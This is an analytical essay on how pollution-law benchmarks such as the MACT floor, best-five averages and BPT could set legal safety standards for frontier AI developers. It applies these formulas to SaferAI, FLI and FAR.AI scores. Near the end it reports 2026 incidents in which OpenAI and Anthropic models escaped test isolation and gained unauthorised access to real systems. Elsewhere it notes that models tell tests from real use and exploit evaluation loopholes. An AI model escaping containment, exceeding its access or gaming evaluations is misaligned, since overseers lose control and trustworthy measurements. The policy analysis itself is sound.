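Each company will write its own minimum standards under the accord, so they are not equivalent to the MACT floor. The accord does not require the six sets of standards to match, or any company to meet the strictest set. The equivalent in pollution law would be for each plant to choose its own limit and then hire an inspector to check it.

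The accord might still create a common-practice benchmark, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If all six adopted a practice, it would be hard to deny that it was "widely-accepted" or an industry consensus under the state laws. A practice that one company resisted might not qualify, so the least willing company could have considerable influence over the benchmark.

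The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions possible later laws or regulations without committing anyone to them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start."

### A floor that feasibility does not cap

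*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026, would have a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for every covered developer's framework. The regulator would use its own judgement "rather than averaging industry custom or defaulting to industry best practices."

The group thus rejects both common practice and automatic reliance on the leaders, but it still wants the regulator to study what developers do. The evidence for each new set of standards would include companies' published commitments and research, technical analysis from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independent research, and government examiners' findings. In its 2025 paper on SB 53, the group had suggested that federal standards could identify best practices emerging from companies' commitments. Under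 the blueprint, those commitments would still count as evidence but would not decide the level of the standards.

The most important sentence for choosing a benchmark is "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it." If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. The regulator could also require more than any developer had yet done, for example if independent research showed that current safeguards were inadequate. As with BAT, the best performer's results would be strong evidence but not a ceiling. Unlike with the MACT floor, no fixed formula would link those results to the standard, so the best performer could not predict how far its own improvement would tighten the rule.

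The blueprint would also let the regulator replace a technical requirement if a better or cheaper method became available, but not lower the margin of safety that the previous standards gave the public. A general decline in industry practice would therefore not lower the floor, as it would with a consensus benchmark.

Under the blueprint, government examiners, never private verifiers, would decide whether a framework was adequate. The FRONTIER Act would give much of that work to IVOs. If a company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would have to stop further development or deployment until they settled the dispute.

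The blueprint is an advocacy group's proposal and has no legal force. It would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and states could set stricter rules in the meantime.

### Competitors in companies' own frameworks

Some companies' frameworks have tied safeguards to what competitors do, but mostly by allowing a developer to do less if a rival is careless, which is the opposite of a best-performer standard.

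OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a clause of this kind, under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that real-world risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

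Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a similar provision in its 2024 and 2025 versions. Under this provision, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another company reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 included a more general condition, under which the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

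The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good if a criminal can get the same help from another company's model. That may be true of some kinds of misuse, but it is a weaker reason for relaxing controls on a model that might itself act dangerously, because each uncontrolled model is a separate risk. American pollution law has no equivalent, so a plant can't exceed its limit just because a neighbour has exceeded its own, even if the river is already dirty.

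These clauses could also weaken a law that holds a developer to its own framework, as the state laws do. A developer that met a clause's conditions could lower its safeguards and argue that it was still following its framework.

A promise to keep up with competitors can instead raise a developer's safeguards. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's revised policy committed the company to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. This is close to a self-imposed best-performer standard. It is much harder to check than an emissions limit, because companies publish only part of what they do and there is no shared scale for comparing their efforts.

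### No top-percentage formula

None of the laws, bills, codes and proposals described here uses a formula like the Clean Air Act's top 12 percent, or sets safeguards at the average of a leading group of developers. Only the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions averaging, and it rejects the approach.

The AI laws also don't specify whose practices count toward a consensus, which such a formula would need. EPA has to define a category before it can find the best performers in it, but the AI laws specify only which developers must comply. For example, California's duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the "industry" whose consensus matters could include many smaller firms. If those firms have weaker safeguards, an industry-wide consensus would be a looser benchmark than one among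 the largest developers.

A formula would also need a numerical score for each developer. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act require companies to publish information about their frameworks and the results of their risk assessments, but companies choose many of the tests and thresholds themselves. Even with all of these documents, a regulator would have to decide how to score safeguards before it could rank the developers or average the best of them.

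## The pollution formulas applied to AI developers' scores

None of the AI laws gives developers a numerical score, but outside researchers have started to, so the pollution formulas can be tried on real data. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. All 12 had published a frontier AI framework, as they had promised to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They include the best-known frontier developers, but also the chip maker Nvidia and smaller firms such as G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

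### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The researchers wrote 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion concerns one kind of commitment, for example whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification:** finding dangers, including unfamiliar ones, and working out how they could cause harm
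- **Risk analysis:** deciding how much risk is acceptable and which test results should trigger stronger safeguards
- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards themselves, and checks that they still work
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company discloses

A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on most criteria. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave each dimension a quarter of the total. Two of them scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

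| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
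| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding scale. They call their criteria aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop such practices.

### Four benchmarks from one set of scores

With emissions, lower is better. Here a developer meets a benchmark by scoring at or above it. A category of 12 is small enough for the Clean Air Act's best-five rule:

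(34 + 33 + 24 + 21 + 20) ÷ 5 = 26.4

| Benchmark | Level | Developers below it |
|---|---|---|
| Best performer | 34 | 11 |
| Average of the best five | 26.4 | 10 |
| Mean of all 12 | 19.1 | 7 |
| Median | 18 | 5 |

The best-five average is well below the best score, but almost as many companies would have to change to meet it. Ten of the 12 fall short, including G42, Meta and Google DeepMind, which are among the best five themselves. This is because Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of the rest. OpenAI, in second place, scores nine points more than G42 in third, and the average falls between them. The same two developers would meet any benchmark from 25 to 33. Using the average instead of the best score would reduce how much the others have to improve. Google DeepMind would need 6.4 more points to reach the average and 14 to match Anthropic.

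Applying the 12 percent rule without the exception for small categories would set a much stricter standard. Twelve percent of 12 developers is 1.44, which EPA would round up to two. The top two scores average 33.5, a standard only Anthropic would meet.

BPT would give a regulator more freedom. It could treat Anthropic and OpenAI as the exemplary firms and again get 33.5. Or it could call the whole industry inadequate, because even the leader earned only about a third of the marks, and take a standard from other industries, as EPA did with tanneries. It would then need evidence that practices from aviation or nuclear power work for AI.

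### One limit or four

EPA sets a separate floor for each pollutant, and a regulator could do the same for each dimension of safety. The last row of this table gives the peer ceiling, the score a developer would get if it matched the best developer's score on each criterion.

| Benchmark | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer | 32 | 28 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
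| Average of the best five | 25.0 | 23.6 | 31.6 | 34.0 | 26.4 |
| Mean | 16.7 | 16.8 | 20.7 | 22.4 | 19.1 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Peer ceiling | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

Only OpenAI meets all four best-five averages, and it clears the governance average by one point. Anthropic has the highest overall score but would fail the standard for risk analysis, where it scores 21 against an average of 23.6. Meta meets only the risk analysis average, and G42 meets only the governance average.

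If the regulator instead based the standard on the best performer in each dimension, no developer would comply. OpenAI leads on identification and analysis, and Anthropic leads on treatment and governance. The four leading scores average 37.5, which is higher than either company's overall score.

Dividing the assessment more finely makes the standard stricter still. The best-performer benchmark is 34 with one overall score, averages 37.5 with four dimensions, and reaches the peer ceiling of 54 with 65 criteria. The evidence about the developers is the same each time, so a regulator could add 20 points to a best-performer standard by scoring the 65 criteria separately instead of using one overall score.

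### What the peer ceiling is made of

The peer ceiling of 54 percent is three times the median, and Stelling and colleagues take it as a sign that companies could do much better by copying one another. This argument is fairly convincing for governance. G42 scored 90 percent for its management committee on AI risk, where no other company scored above 25. OpenAI scored 90 percent for an internal group that advises its leaders on safety, and Anthropic scored 75 percent for an executive responsible for its framework. Nothing obvious stops one company from having all three. The D.C. Circuit accepted composite floors for boilers partly on similar grounds.

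The ceiling for risk analysis is 39 percent because no company has good methods for others to copy. None states how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable, and none scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse. The researchers suggest that the problem in governance is getting companies to adopt known practices, while in risk analysis someone may first have to invent them. A benchmark based on peers can help spread existing practices but does little to produce new ones.

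For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the "frontier five" of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The researchers defined this group by the capability of the companies' models at the time. Amazon, for instance, scored 74 percent for measures to protect a model's files from theft, while Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40 percent. Frontier developers may be able to learn from companies outside the group. But a company with less capable models may find it easier to write ambitious promises, because it is under less pressure to carry them out.

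### When the leading group is the whole industry

A law on frontier AI might cover far fewer than 12 developers. If it covered only SaferAI's frontier five, the average of the best five would be the average of all the developers covered, which is 24.8.

With only five companies, the benchmark would also lose its protection against low scorers. xAI's score has no effect on the best-five average in the group of 12, because xAI is not among the best five, but in a group of five it would count as much as Anthropic's. If xAI then abandoned its framework and scored zero, the benchmark for everyone would fall from 24.8 to 21.6.

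Companies do weaken their frameworks. In August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced several uses of "would" with "may", and SaferAI lowered some of xAI's scores as a result. Under a best-five rule for five developers, such a change would slightly relax the standard for xAI's competitors as well as for xAI.

A sixth company makes little difference. The White House accord has six signatories, and if xAI's score stands in for SpaceX, they score 34, 33, 21, 20, 16 and 16. The best-five average leaves out only one of the scores of 16:

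average of the best five: (34 + 33 + 21 + 20 + 16) ÷ 5 = 24.8

mean of all six: 140 ÷ 6 = 23.3

The rule is therefore only 1.5 points stricter than ordinary practice. In any group of six, this difference is one-fifth of the distance between the mean and the worst score, so it is large only if one company scores very far below the others.

Adding low-scoring companies has the opposite effect. Six other companies, including Mistral, had made the promise in Seoul but had not published a framework. The last row of this table assumes that a law covers them too and that each scores zero.

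| Companies covered | Best performer | Average of best five | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier five | 34 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 21 |
| Six accord signatories | 34 | 24.8 | 23.3 | 20.5 |
| All 12 with frameworks | 34 | 26.4 | 19.1 | 18 |
| 12 plus six without | 34 | 26.4 | 12.7 | 13.5 |

As the law covers more companies, the mean and the median fall sharply, while the best-five average rises slightly and then stays the same. The best-performer benchmark does not change as long as Anthropic is covered. A benchmark based on common practice is therefore strictest when the law covers only the leading firms, and a best-five average works best when there are many firms outside the leading group.

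A legislature could avoid the collapse by measuring practice across a wider group than the one it regulates. If it calculated the benchmark from all 12 companies but applied it only to the five frontier developers, their benchmark would rise from 24.8 to 26.4. The increase comes entirely from G42's score replacing xAI's in the average. Frontier developers could reasonably question whether a company with less capable models is a fair comparison.

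### How much the scores can support

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and that lead depends on the researchers' judgement. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from 50 to 75 percent would add about 0.4 points to the overall score, so three such changes could put OpenAI first. That would barely change the level of a best-performer standard, but it could determine which company violated it.

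SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Leaving G42 out lowers the best-five average from 26.4 to 25.2 and the governance average from 34.0 to 30.6. Anthropic and OpenAI are still the only companies above the overall average, and OpenAI is still the only one to meet all four floors, so the possible conflict of interest doesn't affect the main results. It matters more for the peer ceiling, because G42 has the best score on several criteria.

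A bigger problem is that some of the frameworks have changed. The researchers scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic substantially revised it on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not, mainly because the total risk depends on what every frontier developer does. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

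Suppose these revisions lowered Anthropic's score by five points. The best-performer benchmark would fall by one point, to OpenAI's 33, and the best-five average would also fall by one, to 25.4. On the criterion about pausing, the peer ceiling would fall only if OpenAI, Meta and xAI all retreated too, because all three had matched Anthropic's score of 50 percent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause, and that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The 2025 scores are therefore better for testing the formulas than for judging the companies today.

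EPA would also adjust the average for variability. Its upper prediction limit adds an allowance to emissions, so the equivalent here would subtract one from the score. The five leading scores have a standard deviation of 6.66, and the multiplier for five results at 99 percent confidence is 3.75. If a regulator checked each developer once, the formula would give:

26.4 − 3.75 × 6.66 × √(1/5 + 1/1) = −0.9

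A developer with no framework would pass. The formula fails because the five results are too few and too far apart. It would also be hard to justify for a written policy, which doesn't fluctuate as a chimney's emissions do. A regulator that tested working safeguards would get results that do vary between tests, but with so few developers the formula could easily fail in the same way.

### Promises and working safeguards

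SaferAI's scores measure what a company has written down. A company could earn good marks for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold was far too high, or lose marks by keeping a strong safeguard private. It could also break its written promises. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework.

For the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers more than documents, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Anthropic scored highest at 2.66, then OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). The average of the best five scores is 1.83, which three companies meet, and the average of all nine is 1.27.

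The index ranks the five companies that appear in both studies in almost the same order as SaferAI does. Only Meta and Google DeepMind change places, and SaferAI scored them one point apart. The two studies are not fully independent, though, because the index's own experts graded frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

The separate grades agree less well. On written frameworks, the five best companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The "current harms" grade includes safety tests, privacy and the record of real incidents. On that grade, Z.ai and Alibaba, neither of which has published a framework, replace Meta and xAI in the top five. The grade also covers matters such as military use, so it is only a rough measure of safeguards against catastrophe. Even so, by this measure, a regulator that used written frameworks to choose its leading group would have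 chosen two of the wrong companies.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, the best-five average was 1.87. The fall to 1.83 is too small to mean much, because the companies, indicators and experts changed slightly, but it shows that a benchmark based on the leaders doesn't have to rise every time a regulator recalculates it.

Direct tests of models give very different results depending on the conditions. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compared how often models from different developers gave harmful answers. When testers asked for harmful content directly, eight models from five developers gave it between 0 and 4.3 percent of the time on average. Models from Anthropic and Meta both scored zero. The best performer and the average are so close here that choosing between them as the standard barely matters. When testers tried to get around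 the safeguards, some models gave harmful answers far more often, and the differences between models grew sharply.

The closest thing to a measured ranking of frontier developers is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research non-profit FAR.AI. FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat each one's safeguards. It counted a method as reliable if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cyberattacks.

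| Developer | SaferAI overall score | SaferAI score for safeguards against misuse | Estimated cost of defeating the model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 40 | More than $14,000 (no method found) |
| OpenAI | 33 | 40 | More than $14,000 (no method found) |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 40 | Less than $300 |
| xAI | 16 | 10 to 30 | Less than $300 (the weakest of the four) |

The two companies that SaferAI ranked highest overall for their frameworks also had the strongest safeguards, and xAI was last on both. With only four companies, though, a random order would agree this well one time in 12. The link may also be indirect, since a company that spends heavily on safety is likely to have both a detailed framework and good safeguards.

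Scores on the criteria for safeguards against misuse should have predicted the result best, but they did not. Google DeepMind tied with Anthropic and OpenAI on these criteria at 40 percent, but defeating its model cost at most about a fiftieth as much as defeating theirs. SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025 and FAR.AI tested models in use in 2026, so the gap could partly reflect later changes. It still suggests that a standard based on written commitments could treat two developers as equals when their safeguards are very different.

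FAR.AI's results would be awkward to put into a pollution formula. The test did not find the limit of the two best models, so their true cost is unknown, much like emissions below EPA's detection level. Counting each leader at $14,000 gives an average of about $7,000 for the four developers. That average depends almost entirely on where the testers stopped, and it would rise if they raised their budget.

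FAR.AI avoided the problem by publishing a list of attacks that every frontier model should be able to withstand using only defences that other developers already run. Like the MACT floor, this minimum standard is based on what companies have achieved in practice, but it sets a pass mark, so it needs no average. FAR.AI tested only a sample of possible attacks, so it stresses that passing doesn't prove a model is secure.

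## Arguments for each benchmark in frontier AI duties

A list of attacks that every model should withstand, like FAR.AI's, is fair only if other developers can run the defences that one developer runs. A legal duty set at the best developer's level depends on the same assumption and two more. The other two benchmarks, an average of the leaders and practicable technology, have their own assumptions. Some of these assumptions come from writers on AI policy, but most are inferences from pollution law.

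### The best performer

The argument for holding every developer to the level of the best one has three premises:

1. If one developer uses a safeguard, others can use it too. This is an inference from pollution law, though Anthropic's chief executive says something similar about AI.
2. One weak developer can harm everyone. This is an inference from how AI could cause harm, and it has no close parallel in the pollution cases.
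3. Copying a safeguard costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. This is also an inference, and it would justify leaving cost out, as the MACT floor does.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are feasible. Other companies can adopt a safety technique once that company publishes it.

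The obvious objection is that rivals can't copy what developers keep secret, whether for commercial reasons or because the details would help an attacker. OpenAI and two outside firms published reports on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but OpenAI left some facts undisclosed, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Secrecy also makes it hard to identify the best performer. In mid-August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused some training and that Anthropic saw no need to. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

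A regulator with access to both companies could have made the comparison correctly. It could also require a result and leave the method to each developer, as pollution limits do, so the leader wouldn't have to publish its methods. A filter trained on private data would be hard to share, but some practices are easier. For example, Anthropic published its rules for isolating and monitoring models during risky tests, and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to them.

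Different models also need different safeguards. If a company lets people download its model, it can't rely on a filter on its own servers, because users can run the model without the filter. Strict isolation makes sense for a model that can break into computers but is unnecessary for one that can't. EPA would handle these differences with subcategories. Grouping models by capability seems reasonable, since more capable models can do more damage. Grouping them by how developers release them is riskier, because it could give the easiest limit to downloadable models, which nobody can recall once they're released. It would be safer to require the same result from all models of similar capability, even if some developers then couldn't release theirs for download. The brick ruling was just as hard on kilns with dirty clay.

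The premise about weak developers is easier to defend. If nine plants on a river are clean and one is dirty, the river is still mostly clean. But a criminal looking for help from an AI model can go straight to the developer with the weakest safeguards. Suppose that four developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth has a 2 percent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

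1 − (0.999⁴ × 0.98) = 2.4 percent

If the four careful developers halve their own risk, the total falls only to 2.2 percent. If the fifth developer instead lowers its risk to match the other four, the total falls to 0.5 percent.

A developer with weak safeguards may also have a model too weak to cause a catastrophe, but a law can allow for this by covering only the most capable models. Careless developers in other countries are a harder problem because the law may not reach them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as well as set common standards at home. A domestic duty would still remove the risk from domestic developers.

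At least one cost estimate is available. After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of what its models do and how they reason. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports the company's estimate that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Monitoring would therefore use about one-sixth of the total (20 of every 120 units), or less if the company doesn't monitor everything, rather than the fifth of a computing cluster that eWeek describes. That is expensive, but a company that can afford to train frontier models can probably afford it.

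Staff may be harder to find than computing power. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, and a small developer may not have that many. Copying should cost less than inventing, because the leader has already paid for the failed attempts. Still, this premise can only be true of particular safeguards. A best-performer standard that ignored cost would require all of the leader's safeguards, even expensive ones that achieved little.

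Even if all three premises are true, the leader might hide or delay a good safeguard to avoid tightening its own limit. So far, AI leaders have sometimes done the opposite. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same. This fits Puller's prediction that a leading firm may want the regulator to impose its methods on rivals.

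Amodei also describes an incentive that doesn't depend on the law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to get the job.

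This evidence comes from a time when no law required developers to match the leader's practice, so it is a weak guide to what would happen under such a law. A legislature could reduce the risk by borrowing from the MACT floor, which leaves out some plants that improved only recently. For example, a new safeguard might not count toward the standard until its developer had used it for six months, but other developers could go without it during that time.

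### The average of the best

The case for averaging a leading group of developers also has three premises, all of them inferences from pollution law:

1. No single firm sets the rule.
2. One lucky measurement matters less.
3. A standard at the leaders' average protects the public well enough.

Basing the standard on a single firm's safeguards carries some risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposals. A company in that position might favour safeguards it can afford and its rivals can't. It would have less influence over the required level of safeguards if the standard were an average of the best firms.

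An average-of-best standard is difficult to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the current number at "roughly five frontier labs." An average of the best five would therefore cover the whole industry, as SaferAI's scores showed, and each firm would control a fifth of the result. Five companies that meet regularly to discuss standards could also coordinate to move the average much more easily than 50 plants could. The regulator could average only the best two or three, but that would be close to a best-performer standard.

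Instead of using an average, a legislature can prevent one firm from setting the rule by leaving the decision to the regulator, as the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation does. This works only if the regulator is independent of the leading companies.

The premise about luck has a firmer basis in statistics. Suppose that five developers have equally good safeguards, each worth a score of 50, but that a test's result is typically off by 10 points in either direction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the five results will be about 61.6 on average:

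50 + (1.163 × 10) = 61.6

Suppose five developers have equally good safeguards, and each developer's test score varies randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The best of five such scores is, on average, 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so a best-performer standard would be set at about 62. If the regulator tested all five developers again, each would have only about a one in eight chance of passing. The average of the five scores would usually be within 4.5 points of 50.

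Luck in test results matters a great deal for pollution standards because EPA often has only three runs from a plant. AI developers can repeat many tests cheaply, and Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations are run many thousands of times. A regulator could account for luck by retesting the best model, so it may not need to use other developers' results.

Averaging also can't remove an error that affects every developer in the same way. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If every leading model behaves better under test, the leaders' average will look safer than it is.

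The remaining premise is that an average protects the public well enough. An average-of-best standard binds every developer, so a careless one has to improve. The objection that the worst harm may come from the weakest developer partly overlooks this. In the example of five developers, the average risk is 0.48 percent. If the weakest developer cuts its risk from 2 percent to that level and the others stay the same, the total falls from 2.4 percent to 0.9 percent. Matching the best would cut it to 0.5 percent, so the average achieves most of the improvement.

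But the four careful developers may not stay where they are. If each lets its risk rise from 0.1 percent to the permitted 0.48 percent, the total becomes:

1 − 0.9952⁵ = 2.4 percent

A standard based on the average of the whole industry can redistribute risk without reducing it below its level before the law, so it would need a further rule against backsliding. Trading would be worse, because a careless developer could buy the right not to improve.

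### Practicable technology and a cost comparison

A standard modelled on BPT would require good existing practice unless its cost was wholly out of proportion to what it achieved. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Many safeguards are too new for anyone to know how well they work. Several authors say this about AI.
2. Before requiring an untested safeguard of everyone, a regulator should check that it is worth its cost. This is an inference from BPT, with some support from the law of negligence.
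3. The regulator can make that comparison. This is an inference too, and the most doubtful of the three premises.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that many AI safety practices are at an early stage and that risks change quickly. They recommend that lawmakers begin mainly with broad principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how companies apply them, and probably move toward specific rules over time. Bengio and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed.

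This premise is weaker than it was in 2024, because some safeguards have now been in use for years. But a new kind of model may need a new safeguard, and there will probably always be some that nobody has tested for long. A more serious objection is that a cost comparison could become an excuse for delay. BPT's lenient test would prevent much of that delay by giving the safeguard the benefit of the doubt.

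A standard that compares costs can still be strict. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't have one, but the court still found that the owner had breached its duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Under that reasoning, an AI developer could have to do more than is usual in its industry.

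Lost cargo has a market price, however, and an AI catastrophe does not. Suppose that a company uses $2 billion worth of computing a year and that monitoring it adds 20 percent, or $400 million. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the monitoring pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of one by:

$400 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500

One expert might believe that monitoring lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, making it worth $1 billion a year, while another might say 1 in 100,000, making it worth $10 million. There have been too few catastrophes to tell who is right, so the regulator's answer depends on which expert it believes.

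A company's potential legal bill is no better as a measure. Kierans and colleagues point out that US law caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident at the amount of insurance available to it, however large the damage. An AI developer could similarly go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe, so its own expected losses would understate the benefits of a safeguard.

The uncertainty matters less under BPT's lenient test. If "wholly out of proportion" means costing more than ten times the benefit, the regulator would reject the monitoring only when it lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by less than 1 in 25,000. The two experts would still disagree, but many other experts with different estimates would agree on the decision.

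A regulator could also avoid putting a price on catastrophe. In the paper mill case, EPA compared dollars with pounds of BOD and did not have to put a dollar value on a healthier river. The nearest equivalent for AI might be to compare a safeguard's cost with how much more an attacker must spend to misuse the model. This would work for filters, but developers have no similar unit for the risk that a model escapes their control. For now, a cost comparison is probably most useful for ruling out expensive safeguards that barely work, and least useful for deciding how much protection is enough.

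Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information. They think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This supports a flexible standard but casts doubt on whether a regulator could do the cost comparison well. Developers would supply most of the figures and have an interest in overstating the cost.

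### When the leaders are inadequate

The three benchmarks share a weakness, which a critic could put as an argument with two premises:

1. Each benchmark takes its level mainly from what developers already do. This is true of the pollution formulas.
2. Even the best developers may not do enough. Several writers on AI make this claim.

If both are true, a developer could comply fully with any of the three benchmarks and still be dangerous.

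Events in 2026 support the second premise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reports that, during security tests, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and reached other systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence when it needed several. OpenAI and Anthropic were the top two developers in SaferAI's ranking and the Future of Life Institute's index.

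Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, and eWeek includes Meta among the companies affected. A best-performer standard based on how developers isolated their models in spring 2026 might therefore have made an inadequate practice the legal requirement, and an average-of-best standard would have been no stricter.

Experts who look beyond containment also judge the leading companies inadequate. The Future of Life Institute grades companies separately on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The highest grade was a D+, and reviewers called even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate." Mowshowitz makes much the same criticism of Amodei's race to the top, arguing that Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate." These are expert judgements, not measurements, but the low scores from Stelling and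 colleagues are consistent with them.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a whole industry can become careless without anyone intending it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had seen damage to its seals on earlier flights, but managers came to treat the damage as acceptable because those flights landed safely. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI has no mature standard to compare with, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. A benchmark taken from existing practice would then give that baseline legal force.

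They admit that their evidence is consistent with this process but doesn't prove it, since the same changes in company policy could reflect learning. They suggest looking at what prompts each change. A company that is learning should respond to new safety information, while one that is drifting should respond to its competitors.

The leaders' record is mixed by this test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links its stronger safeguards to the July incident and to early evidence that its next model might be extremely good at hacking. Anthropic also strengthened its isolation and monitoring within weeks. Both responses look like learning. But some companies that weakened their promises to pause cited their competitors, which looks more like drift.

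A defender of peer benchmarks could reply that the incidents show only that the best developers made mistakes. The others may be worse, so making everyone match the best would still be an improvement. This argument supports keeping the benchmark as a minimum, but it doesn't justify treating compliance as proof of safety.

An inadequacy exception like the one in BPT would let the regulator require more than any developer already does. It would have been most useful before July 2026. Computer security specialists have long used several layers of defence in case one fails, so a regulator could have borrowed the idea and probably shown that it would work for AI tests. Once Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their own defences, a best-performer standard could have spread the improvements to other developers without an exception.

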